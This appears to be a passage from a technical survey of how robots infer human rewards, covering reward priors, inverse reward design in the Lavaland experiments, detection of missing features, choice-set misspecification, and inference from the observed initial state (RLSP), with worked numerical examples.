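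Shah and colleagues doubt that the second method is more principled, even though it is a single application of Bayes' rule. Centring the prior on the specified reward assumes that the person's own reward is probably close to it. But people usually give a robot a task because they want something changed in a room they have already arranged to suit themselves, so the reward they specify will differ predictably from the reward that explains the room. However, a prior that gives the specified reward little probability may leave the robot with no reason to do its task.

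They tested both methods in three small worlds while varying the width of the prior. The methods performed very similarly, with some evidence that adding the rewards was slightly more robust. The similarity is not surprising for features that the room gives no evidence about. For those features, a prior centred at zero yields an inferred weight of zero, so adding the specified weight gives just the specified weight. A prior centred on the specified weight gives the same result. The two methods can therefore differ only on features that the room gives evidence about, so this comparison can't show which centre is safer for the other features.

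In another of their tests, a vase stands on the robot's route but nowhere near any route the person would have taken, so the unbroken vase is no evidence that the person was careful with it. The robot infers a weight close to zero for broken vases and walks through the vase. Centring the prior on the specified reward would not have helped, because that reward doesn't mention vases either. Two agents that penalise change, one measuring it from the starting state and the other from inaction, both spare the vase without needing any belief about what the person thought of it.

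This robot plans with a single best estimate of the reward, so it can't respond to how uncertain it is about the vase. Shah and colleagues suggest that a full posterior could support more cautious policies. A robot with a full posterior might go around the vase, but that would again depend on the mean and width of the prior and on how much reward it would lose by taking the detour.

A designer can also choose a separate prior for each feature. Merker and colleagues do this after sorting the features using the demonstrations and a language model. If the person demonstrated a feature well, the robot keeps what it inferred. If the person neglected a relevant feature, the robot discards its inference and starts from a flat prior, which favours no weight over another. If the language model classifies a feature as irrelevant to the task, the robot uses a prior concentrated near zero, and theVprior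 is tighter the higher the probability of irrelevance the language model assigns. In one of their examples, a robot carrying coffee learns from the demonstrations to keep away from a laptop, remains uncertain about how far to keep from a person, and assumes that an apple on the table doesn't matter.

In simulation, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, this prior gave 13.0% more reward after five questions than the standard method, which keeps the original inferences, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain for a single combination was 30.8%, after four questions. Merker and colleagues used the prior to choose questions, not to plan cautiously. If a worst-case planner used it, the robot would be very wary of changing its distance from the person and almost indifferent to knocking the apple off the table. This difference would come from a language model's interpretation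 of the task description, because the demonstrations contain no reliable evidence about either.

### Averaging over every reward that fits

To avoid favouring any one reward function, an agent can average over all those consistent with what people do. Lazzati and Metelli developed a method of this kind for an agent that has watched an expert and must act in a new environment. The average requires a *measure*, which sets how much each region of possible reward functions counts. A common choice gives equal weight to every reward function whose values all lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this choice can favour some policies over others before the agent has seen any behaviour.

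A prior that treats all rewards alike can still make some policies more likely than others to be best. For example, a robot chooses between two doors. One leads straight to an armchair, and the other leads to a second choice between a bed, a desk and a sofa. Each of the four places has an independent reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. There are six policies, because each one specifies a door and a plan for the second choice, even if the robot never reaches it. The policy of going to the bed is best when the bed has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/4. The policy of going to the armchair, with the bed as the plan for the second choice, is best only if the armchair has the highest reward and the bed has the second highest, which has a probability of 1/12.

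Lazzati and Metelli instead assume a uniform measure over reward functions that keep two quantities within fixed bounds. One is the value of each state under the best policy, and the other is how much the agent gains or loses by taking a particular action there. For an expert who always acts optimally, this measure gives every deterministic policy the same total weight in the environment where the expert acted, but may not in the new one. They say they use this distribution as a mathematical tool and don't believe people's rewards really follow it.

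After rescaling, the average reward for an action is 1 if the expert took it in that state and 0 if the expert visited the state but did something else. In a state the expert never visited, the algorithm gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, which matches the view that the expert was equally likely to choose any of them. With five actions, each step in an unvisited state earns 0.2, which is less than the agent gets for copying the expert in a visited state but more than it gets for departing from the expert there. If the expert never visited lava, an obstacle that kept the agent from copying the expert could therefore give the agent a reason to step onto the lava.

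The same paper also covers experts who sometimes make mistakes, and its algorithms for this case treat unfamiliar states quite differently. An action's reward is the logarithm of how often the expert took it. In one of the two versions, this frequency is taken relative to that of the expert's most frequent action in the same state. Because the logarithm of zero is not finite, the algorithms replace very small frequencies with a fixed minimum. Every action in a state missing from the data also gets the logarithm of this minimum, which is the lowest possible reward. If the minimum is 0.01, that reward is about −4.6. Lazzati and Metelli's proofs for these versions assume that the expert can reach every state, so enough data would remove the gaps. Until then, the choice of minimum also determines how strongly the agent avoids unfamiliar states.

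### What the hypothesis space leaves out

A prior can give probability only to reward functions in the hypothesis space, and that space may contain none that represents the true reward function well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that this would probably have happened if they had described each square of their grid by its colour values instead of its terrain.

The colours on their maps show why. Targets are yellow, grass is green and lava is red. If these colours are pure, yellow is full red plus full green. The reward is a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values, so a yellow square must be worth as much as a red square and a green square together. No set of weights can make lava and grass both bad and the target good. However wide the robot's posterior is, every reward function in it gets at least one terrain wrong, and planning against the worst of them doesn't add the correct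 one.

But the robot doesn't need a feature called "lava". In a harder version of the experiment, each kind of terrain produced its own pattern across 50 observed numbers, none of which was a lava indicator. When the reward was a weighted sum of those raw numbers, the robot still avoided lava, because some sets of weights that fitted the proxy reward also penalized the lava pattern. In another condition, a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the labels. All the methods did much worse. If the classifier labels a lava square as a target, any reward function over labels must give that square the same reward as a real target.

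A designer can address this with a larger hypothesis space, but must then choose a prior for each added feature. Suppose two sensors both detect lava, and the designer gives each sensor's reading an independent weight with a prior mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1. On a lava square the two weights add up, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Representing the same lava with two features instead of one lowers the average score for crossing with 10 samples from 0.46 to about −0.18, so the typical planner refuses to cross.

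Adding irrelevant features makes the robot cautious about everything. If it tracks the dust in nine corners of a room and knows nothing about their weights, the reward for a route that disturbs the dust in all nine has a standard deviation of 3. The worst of 10 samples averages about −4.6, so the robot will turn down any errand worth less than about 4.6. As with a penalty on change, the designer has to make the robot ignore dust, either by leaving it out of the features or by setting its weights near zero.

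### Counting rooms or counting states

Option value also depends on the description. Krakovna and colleagues draw the next task at random, which amounts to a uniform prior over goal states. Suppose a robot is in a house with four rooms. It can save 2 points by letting a door slam permanently shut, and its next task is worth 6 points if it can still do it.

If the designer describes each room as one state, losing a room removes 1/4 of the possible goals. The expected loss is 1.5 points, so the robot lets the door slam. Now suppose the room behind that door is the kitchen, and the designer divides it into seven states while leaving the other rooms as one each. There are ten states, and losing the kitchen removes 7/10 of the possible goals. The expected loss rises to 4.2 points, so the robot holds the door open. The expected loss from losing any other room falls to 0.6 points, even though the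 house and the household's wishes are the same.

A planner that considered the worst of all the goals would not be affected, because seven kitchen goals can't lower a minimum more than one does. But it would not give up a single state for any saving below 6 points. The problem also returns if the planner samples goals. If it draws ten from the ten-state map, there is a 35% chance that none of them lies in a particular one-state room, and the planner will then treat losing that room as harmless. If it draws them from a map that counts rooms, the chance is under 6%.

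The number of states per room is a reference point because it determines how large a change losing a room is. Giving each room an equal share and dividing that share among its states would remove the effect of the kitchen's seven states, but the designer would have to decide that rooms are the right unit. A record of the household's requests would be better. If 40% of requests involve the kitchen, losing it subtracts 2.4 points under either map.

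### When evidence corrects the prior

Enough evidence about a feature will overrule a bad prior on its weight. Suppose two robots have prior means of 0 and −3 for the lava weight, both with a standard deviation of 1, and both receive the same reports of the true weight, with noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. After n reports, the robots' estimates differ by 3/(n + 1), which is 0.3 after 9 reports and 0.03 after 99. But if the prior treats the weights as independent, reports about grass leave the difference at 3.

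The robot arm in Merker and colleagues' paper seeks the evidence it lacks by asking people to choose between two movements. It picks the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In a study with 12 people, the robot that started with a flat prior on the neglected feature learned a significantly better reward after ten questions than the one that kept its misleading inferences. But an answer gives no direct information about a feature that is the same in both movements, and the robot has little reason to ask about a feature whose weight it already takes to be near zero. If the language model was wrong about the apple, that mistake in the prior makes the robot less likely to ask the question that would correct it.

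Bajgar and colleagues' experiments show how much accurate uncertainty estimates matter. They compared their method with an older one, AVRIL, on 100 random grid worlds where the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 squares. The true reward fell inside the method's 90% interval for 90% of squares with the new method and 52% with AVRIL. When the agent could choose where the expert should start the next demonstration, AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests, while the new method nearly matched a much slower procedure that samples from the exact posterior. The true rewards in these worlds were drawn from a bell curve, so a bell-shaped prior suited them, but nobody knows whether such a prior suits a real household.

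### Detecting that something is missing

More evidence can't move probability to a reward function outside the hypothesis space, but it may show that the space is missing something. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), the robot infers both the reward and the person's reliability, rather than assuming a fixed value for reliability. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred reliability *situational confidence*. The person seems reliable if some reward function in the space explains a demonstration well, and seems to act almost at random if none does. The robot can take apparent randomness as a sign that the person cares about something it can't represent.

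Researchers tested the idea with 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup. The robot's model included three features: the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When people were asked to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct reward with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they were asked to keep it away from their own bodies, confidence was low under every hypothesis, because the model had no feature for that distance.

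In a separate study, people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When a correction concerned a feature the robot's model left out, the robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that took every correction at face value. When the model included the feature, the two robots did equally well.

After detection, the robot still has to choose what to do. At a confidence of zero, every reward function makes the demonstration equally probable, so the posterior is the same as the prior. If the robot keeps planning, it avoids the misleading inference but goes back to the designer's starting assumptions, including those about lava or vases. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification, which avoids relying on those assumptions if somebody is there to answer.

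The method can fail to detect a missing feature when a known feature happens to explain the behaviour. From another starting position, some people who were protecting their clothes from the coffee also moved the cup away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took routes that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence fell when all 12 demonstrations were combined. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in larger hypothesis spaces, where some reward function will fit almost any single demonstration. A designer who adds features to avoid leaving one out therefore also makes any that are still missing harder to detect.

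The method also raises false alarms. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. By the robot's measure, the best movement lowers the cup to table height immediately and keeps it there, so individual demonstrations looked poor even though the robot knew the relevant feature. The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people move.

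Above all, detecting a missing feature requires a demonstration that the known features explain poorly. Suppose everyone had guided the arm from the far side of the room, where the cup could not come near them. The three known features would have explained their movements well, so the robot would have been confident. It might then have swung the coffee past the next person to stand beside it. An earlier paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), looks for neglected features by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations, because it assumes that people hold steady what they attend to. A feature that never had a chance to vary looks as steady as one people attended to, so this method would not flag it either. More demonstrations would help only if the missing feature mattered in some of them, and someone has to think to include those.

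## The training environment as the measure of novelty

In inverse reward design, the robot knows which environment the designer was testing it in, or imagined it working in, when writing the proxy reward. This lets the robot judge which parts of the proxy the designer had reason to get right, without a baseline state. But lava looks risky to the robot because the training environment had none, so the method may only have replaced a baseline state with a baseline environment.

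### How a proxy becomes evidence

In the model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the robot reasons backwards from the proxy, which the designer probably wrote because it leads to good behaviour in training. The robot plans in the training environment as though the proxy were correct, and works out the average features it would collect there, written φ(proxy). It scores those features under a candidate set of true weights w. Then it compares the result with what other proxies would have achieved:

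P(proxy | w, training environment) = exp[β w · φ(proxy)] / Σ exp[β w · φ(other proxy)]

The sum is over every proxy the designer could have written, and β is the designer's skill, as before. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior.

The proxy's lava weight does not appear in the formula, so it can affect the likelihood only by changing what the robot does in training. If the training environment has no lava, the robot collects none under any proxy, and the true lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in each term of the sum. The likelihood is then the same whether the true lava weight is 0 or −3, so the robot's belief about lava comes from its prior.

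Suppose now that the training environment may contain lava, and that the designer could have written only two proxies. Apart from lava, the two lead to equally good behaviour. Let β be 1, and let the robot start with equal probabilities for lava weights of 0 and −3. If the chosen proxy crosses one lava square and the other proxy avoids it, the likelihoods are

lava weight 0: exp(0) / [exp(0) + exp(0)] = 0.5

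lava weight −3: exp(−3) / [exp(−3) + exp(0)] ≈ 0.047

The table compares this with other training environments.

| What happens in training | Likelihood if lava weight is 0 | Likelihood if lava weight is −3 | Probability that lava is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no lava | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both proxies cross one lava square | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Only the chosen proxy crosses lava | 0.5 | 0.047 | 91% |
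| Only the other proxy crosses lava | 0.5 | 0.953 | 34% |

The designer could have written the same proxy in all four cases. In the third, that proxy counts as approval of lava. In the second, lava is present in training, but the proxy provides no evidence about it because the designer could not have avoided lava by choosing differently. So a feature is unfamiliar in the relevant sense if it is the same across all the behaviours the designer was choosing among.

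Crossing lava is also stronger evidence than avoiding it. The third case multiplies the odds that lava is harmless by about ten. The fourth multiplies the odds that it is harmful by less than two, because a designer who didn't care about lava would have picked the avoiding proxy half the time.

The sum takes a lot of computation because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations. The robot infers the reward as if it had watched a person follow the proxy β times in the training environment. This works because the method treats a proxy only as a statement about which behaviour is good in that environment.

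### The Lavaland experiments

The main tests used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, and compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used one of the two shortcuts and then planned for the worst case.

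In the first of four conditions, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, which appeared only in the test.

The second gave the robot two sensors that agreed throughout training. On lava, the first sensor read "grass" and the second read "target". If a real target is worth 1 point, training can't show whether that point comes from the first sensor's reading, the second's, or half from each. A square that only the second sensor reads as a target might therefore be worth 1 point or nothing. Both readings had occurred in training, but never together. The cautious robot heads for a target on which both sensors agree.

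The other two conditions, also described in the previous section, had no lava indicator. The proxy used either 50 raw numbers for each square or a classifier's labels. The intended proxy assigned a reward of 1 to a target, 0.1 to dirt and −0.2 to grass. In the raw-number condition, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these terrains.

The paper shows the results in a bar chart whose scale reaches 40% of runs for the first two conditions and 80% for the last two. In the first two conditions, the robots that inferred a posterior went onto lava less often than the literal robot. The pattern was similar with raw observations.

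Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a different explanation for each kind of robot's poor results with the classifier. The literal robot classifies every square before scoring it, so it has a good chance of mistaking at least one lava square for a target and heading there. The inferring robots must find a linear reward that matches behaviour planned on labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward. Finding a match is much harder than when the proxy is already linear in the raw numbers, because the labels are not a linear function of those numbers.

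These experiments show that a robot can make good use of a correct record of its training environment. They don't test what happens when the record is wrong, because the robot always knew the training map. They also don't test proxies written by people. In the first two conditions, the researchers drew the proxies at random.

Every surprise in Lavaland was also bad, but the likelihood is just as flat for an unseen pot of gold, which the robot would also avoid. In a 2021 episode of AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that, for all the robot knows, the lava could be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. He defended caution because it brings in knowledge the bell-curve prior leaves out, namely that some failures are catastrophic. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that heavier tails would not be enough if they were symmetrical. The prior would need a heavier tail on the bad side. The designer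 has to supply that belief about surprises, because the training environment contains no evidence for it.

An agent's caution also depends on its planning rule. Bajgar and colleagues built a small grid world in which an expert's demonstration left the reward of one square uncertain. An agent that planned with the average reward valued the direct route through that square at 8.0 and the detour at 5.2, so it took the direct route. When the agent had the same evidence but subtracted two standard deviations from the average, it valued the direct route at 2.7 and took the detour.

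### Designing in several environments

A designer can make fewer things unfamiliar by testing in more places. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies the likelihoods:

P(all proxies | w) = P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

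An environment without lava contributes a factor that doesn't depend on the lava weight. Suppose a designer sets the lava weight to −3 in an environment with lava and leaves it at 0 in one without. Averaging the two proxies would give a lava weight of −1.5. Multiplying the factors disregards the 0, because nothing in the second environment depended on the lava weight.

Ratner and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, which is to write a single proxy for all the environments, in two studies. In the first, 30 people used sliders to design rewards for five grid worlds. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Across both studies, writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in environments not used in the design. In the grid worlds, the advantage remained when the researchers also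 treated the single proxy as evidence and inferred a posterior from it.

Follow-up studies varied the environments. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. With only two, the trade-off was easy under either method, and with all five, both methods required the designer to balance everything at once. Another follow-up looked at how many reward functions would produce the desired behaviour in an environment. Where few would, people took longer to find one, but the rewards they found worked better in other environments. This fits the table above, because an environment is informative to the extent that different rewards lead to different behaviour in it.

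The researchers showed the participants the path to reproduce, so the participants did not have to decide what good behaviour was. The robot then planned with the average of its posterior, so the studies measure how well people can convey a reward, not how a cautious robot treats something that was absent from all the environments.

### Letting the robot ask

A feature can be present in training and still have an uncertain weight. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant whose designer would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The designer adjusts the proxy reward until the assistant picks the best flight on the list, a non-stop one for $7, but forgets to penalise overnight flights. When the assistant is later given a different list, it books an overnight flight.

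In their method, the assistant asks the designer to choose between a few reward functions. Here it offers two, both of which ignore stopovers. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. The designer prefers the second, which suggests that avoiding the overnight flight is worth more than the extra $2. The question leaves the list of flights unchanged but reduces the sum in the likelihood to two proxies, which differ on the point in doubt.

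Ordinary inverse reward design learns only which proxy is best. A perfectly rational designer choosing among five proxies can give only five different answers, but comparing the proxies in pairs can reveal their complete ranking, which has 120 possibilities. Mindermann and colleagues tested smaller questions like these with simulated designers in two settings, 100 flights described by 20 features and 20 objects on a 10 by 10 grid, and measured regret in 100 new environments. The robot at first learned less from small questions than from the ordinary method, but it learned more after as few as five answers, even when it picked the questions at random. It did better still when it chose the most informative questions.

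As Mindermann and colleagues admit, questions about a map without lava cannot reveal the reward's weight on lava. They proposed that the robot also help choose the environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a system that does this. After the designer writes each proxy reward, the robot picks the environment where a new proxy would give it the most information about the true reward, and asks the designer to write one that works there.

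They tested it on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than presenting random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road with two other vehicles where the current reward made the car crash. In a study with 14 robotics experts, the method's rewards also caused the fewest violations, such as collisions and leaving the road.

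The robot could propose only environments that its generator could produce. The generator varied the positions of cones and vehicles, so the robot could not have proposed an environment with ice. He and Dragan note that if deployment differs drastically from the environments available during development, the robot may still fail in ways nobody anticipated. The generator's range therefore limits which unfamiliar features the designer can consider.

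Liampas takes the environments from deployment instead, so each batch the robot asks about consists of places it has encountered. In one experiment, each of six batches introduced features absent from the earlier ones. The robot needed about 40 updates to reach optimal performance, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. With questions about a single environment, it came close to optimal performance after about 50 updates but never fully recovered the reward.

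These answers also came from a simulation, and a person would have to answer each question separately for every environment in the batch. Until the answers arrive, the robot relies on caution. Liampas found that cautious robots gave up a lot of reward while they were still unsure, and that some stayed close to where they started. Once the person has answered enough questions about a new feature, it is no longer unfamiliar, and the robot can stop avoiding it if the answers favour it.

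### Evidence or reference point

The training environment looks like a reference point by the first section's test. Suppose two robots face the same map and the same human wishes, including a dislike of lava. A robot whose training had no lava may go around it, while one whose proxy reward led it across lava in training is more likely to go through. The training environment determines what counts as unfamiliar, much as a starting-state baseline determines what counts as changed.

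However, changing the training environment also changes the evidence. If the designer watched the robot cross lava and kept the proxy, that is evidence about what the designer wants, and the robot should take it into account. A fairer test would hold fixed what the designer considered and change only the robot's record of it. The robot's caution would still change, so the record is a reference point. But the record is an assumption rather than a convention, because it can be wrong about which settings the designer considered, and the designer or test logs can show that it is wrong.

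The training environment also works differently from a baseline state. A penalty for leaving the starting state applies whatever people want, while an unfamiliar feature carries no penalty of its own and only leaves the posterior as wide as the prior. Using the training features as an offset is a separate choice, which makes the environment the zero point for reward as well. A designer could keep the inference and choose a different zero point. The claim that inverse reward design replaces a baseline state with a baseline environment is therefore right about the offset but only partly right about the inference, where the environment determines what the proxy is evidence for.

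How easy the record is to check depends on what "considered" means. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a company that fills a warehouse with mock homes and has engineers adjust a household robot's reward until it behaves well in all of them. The company then has the record by definition. But the training environment can also be a situation the designer only imagined. The robot then has to guess what the designer had in mind, as an employee might with a boss, so it needs a model of the designer's expectations as well as their wishes.

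Hadfield-Menell added that designers tend to choose test environments to communicate what matters to them. If the engineers put a vase in every mock living room, they probably care about vases. The method does not use this evidence, because its likelihood treats the rooms as given and it learns only from the proxy.

### When the record is wrong

Suppose the robot's route crosses an antique rug in one mock living room. The record correctly lists the rug, but the designer never considered it. When the designer keeps the proxy, the robot takes this as approval of driving over rugs. With the numbers from the lava example, the probability that driving over rugs is harmless rises from 50% to 91%.

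Worst-case planning offers only limited protection if the robot plans against a sample of reward functions. At even odds that rugs are harmless, the chance that all 10 sampled reward functions treat them as harmless is about 1 in 1,000. After the mistaken approval, it is about 40%, and a robot with such a sample has no reason to avoid the next rug. If the unnoticed route had crossed two rugs and the alternative none, the chance would be 95%. A higher β has the same effect as more rugs, so the more skilful the robot thinks the designer is, the more strongly it takes an oversight as evidence that rugs are harmless.

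The opposite mistake is to leave out of the record something the designer did consider. If the engineers had tested the robot on doormats and been happy for it to cross them, but the record omitted doormats, the robot would have to treat every doormat as new and might refuse to enter a house. This error wastes evidence and makes the robot less useful, but it doesn't make the robot treat something the designer overlooked as approved.

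The robot can also be wrong about which alternatives the designer considered. Suppose the designer tried two proxies, both of which crossed one lava square, and never thought of a third that would have avoided it. The choice between the first two is no evidence about lava, as in the second row of the table. But if the robot believes the designer chose between the first proxy and the third, it will compute the likelihoods in the third row and conclude that lava is probably harmless.

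*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied this kind of error using demonstrations instead of proxies. A simulated person picked the best route from one set of options in a grid world with lava, while the robot assumed a different set. The researchers ran 24 cases for each type of mismatch and compared the robot's performance with how it would have done if it had known the real options. The median loss was zero for every type, so the error often did no harm.

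However, the mean losses differed widely. When the robot's set contained all the person's options and a better one that the person had not considered, the mean loss was 0.23. When the robot's set included such an option but lacked some of the person's, the mean loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. In the latter case, the person's route can be the worst one the robot knows of. In one example, the person chose the better of two poor routes. The robot knew of shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted a long route with a lot of lava.

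Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming the person has too many options, and perhaps check the list with the person. A mistake in the list is easiest to detect when the person picks something the robot had thought impossible. In that case, Freedman and colleagues would have the robot revert to "some safe baseline policy", which somebody would have to choose in advance.

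## The observed initial state: evidence or anchor

A robot that enters a house can learn what people care about from the state of the rooms, without anyone having to write a proxy reward or give a demonstration. If people have lived there for years and a vase is still whole, they have probably been walking around it. According to Turner, the starting state is a good baseline when people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Shah and colleagues use that assumption to have the robot calculate what people must have cared about to leave the rooms as they are. This method might justify the starting-state baseline, or it might only reproduce it from other assumptions.

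### Summing over possible histories

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) assumes that a person, Alice, acted in the room for T steps before the robot arrived. The robot sees only the state she left. It knows how the world works, so for each candidate reward function it can calculate how likely Alice was to leave the room like this:

P(observed state | reward) = Σ P(earlier state) × P(Alice's actions | reward) × P(what those actions led to)

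The sum covers every history that ends in the observed state. Alice's actions follow the usual model of noisy choice. The robot then looks for the reward weights that make the observed state most probable, after allowing for a prior on the weights.

With the numbers from the first section, walking through the vase is worth 6 points to Alice if the vase doesn't matter and −4 if it does, and walking round is worth 4 either way. Alice walks round only 12% of the time if she doesn't care about the vase, and almost always if she does. The robot starts with a 10% probability that the vase matters. Suppose Alice has made one trip when the robot sees that the vase is whole.

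| Where the robot thinks Alice started | Chance of a whole vase if she doesn't care | Chance if she cares | Probability that the vase matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where her shortest route passes through the vase | 12% | nearly 100% | 48% |
| In one of four places, three of which have such a route | 34% | nearly 100% | 25% |
| Where her route goes nowhere near the vase | 100% | 100% | 10% |

A robot that maximises expected reward goes round the vase if this probability is above 20%, so it spares the vase in the first two rows and breaks it in the third. The vase starts out whole in all three rows, but this is evidence that Alice cares about it only to the extent that she would probably have broken it if she hadn't cared. The starting-state baseline compares later states with the room as the robot found it, while RLSP compares that room with the one an indifferent Alice would have left.

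Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain this in terms of effort. Keeping a vase whole takes effort, so the robot needs a reward function that explains why Alice made that effort. Dust settles on a vase under almost any reward function, so the robot doesn't need one that explains the dust. The first section noted that a penalty on change has to ignore dust. This approach deals with that problem, but only if the robot's model of the world is right. A robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that Alice wanted her vases dusty.

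The robot adds what it has inferred to the reward for its own task:

final reward = inferred reward + λ × specified reward

Here λ sets the weight of the task instead of the weight of a penalty.

### Tests in small worlds

Shah and colleagues built grid worlds in which the specified reward usually leaves out something Alice cares about. They compared RLSP with an agent that follows only the specified reward and with two agents that are penalized for change. One is penalized for any difference between the current features and those of the starting state. The other uses *relative reachability*, which penalizes it when it can reach fewer states than it could have by doing nothing. In these tests, RLSP had access to Alice's earlier state.

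| World | Specified reward alone | Penalty on changed features | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, task includes the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
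| Batteries, task omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent penalized for changing features breaks the train immediately, because a broken train stays at its starting position. RLSP infers that Alice wanted the train unbroken, and it puts no weight on the train's position because that doesn't help explain her behavior.

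In the battery world, the train stops unless somebody puts in a new battery every ten steps. There were two batteries at first, but the robot finds only one, and the train is running. Both penalties treat using up the last battery as damage. RLSP infers that Alice used the missing battery to keep the train going, so the robot delivers the other one. It also infers that she dislikes batteries, because the observed state gives little evidence about whether she wanted to keep the train running or get rid of batteries. That mistake does no harm here, but it could in a house where the smoke alarm needs the batteries.

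In the apple world, the robot has no specified task. It finds two apples in a basket that used to be empty, infers that Alice wants apples there, and picks more. No penalty on change could produce this behaviour. Shah and colleagues are not sure the behaviour is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one Alice set.

RLSP's one failure is the far-away vase from the section on reward priors, which Alice had no reason to go near.

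Shah and colleagues chose these worlds to show what the method can and can't do, and they supplied the features by hand. The results show that inference can be right where a baseline is wrong, and vice versa, but not how often either would be right in a real house.

### Assumptions about Alice's past

RLSP does not involve choosing a baseline state, but the robot needs a description of Alice's past. The table above varies one part of that description, her starting place. Her starting place is a reference point by the first section's test. It is an assumption rather than a convention, because Alice did start somewhere and could say where.

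Shah and colleagues also ran RLSP with a uniform prior, which treats every earlier state as equally likely. With the vase on the robot's route, the robot then inferred a weaker dislike of broken vases, because it considered histories in which Alice never had a chance to break one. It also lost a spurious liking for carpets, which arose because the few histories that fitted the known starting place mostly passed over carpets. In the apple world, it inferred that some apples might have been in the basket from the beginning, so it put less weight on them, but it still harvested.

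With the far-away vase, the uniform prior changed the result. Alice might have started at the purple door, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase, so finding it whole became evidence that she cared about it, and the robot went around it. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to be particularly careful about this prior. But the robot spared the vase only because it gave weight to places where Alice had not been. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view of the same world, holding that a robot *should* learn nothing significant about a vase Alice had no occasion to break. A uniform prior fairly describes our ignorance if nobody knows where Alice started, but if the designer knows and uses one anyway, no evidence supports the extra caution.

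The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. In the example, one trip past the vase gives a 48% probability that it matters, two trips give 89% and three give 98%. Shah and colleagues varied the assumed time in their worlds. When the assumed time was too short, performance fell, because one or two actions could have served many goals. When it was too long, the robot still learned what not to do, since a vase that has survived longer is better evidence of care. But it got worse at learning what to do. For example, if Alice picked only two apples in 100 steps, she can't have wanted apples much. In the battery world, the robot had to suppose she waited until the 98th step to put the battery in, which few reward functions explain.

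In these worlds, a robot with the wrong time behaved, at worst, as it would have with the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to people with long plans. RLSP treats the moment the robot arrives as the end of Alice's plan. A robot that arrives while she is redecorating would find bare plaster and might infer that she likes it.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this assumption. Its program takes a snapshot of someone on the way to an unknown goal and treats it as equally likely to come from any point on the path. The program works backwards from the snapshot and needs only 10 sampled paths per goal, compared with more than 300,000 for an earlier method. Its guesses matched people's well in three studies. It still needs a prior over where the person started and a setting for how rational they are.

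Alice's assumed reliability matters as much as the starting place. If she were only a tenth as reliable as the example assumes, one trip past the vase would give a probability of about 15% that she cares about it, instead of 48%, and the robot would break the vase. Taken alone, reliability resembles λ, because it sets how much the evidence counts. But the wider model of Alice also determines what she would have done if she hadn't cared, and therefore which actions are evidence that she does.

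A robot can't tell from the room whether that model is right. On AXRP in 2020, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that somebody who acts perfectly on one set of wishes behaves exactly like somebody with the opposite wishes who always does the worst thing. Shah agreed that this is a problem unless you make additional assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the usual assumption by inferring the wishes of somebody who is still learning to act well, but its observer watches every action. A robot that sees a room only once couldn't tell whether a beginner had arranged it clumsily or an expert had arranged it that way on purpose.

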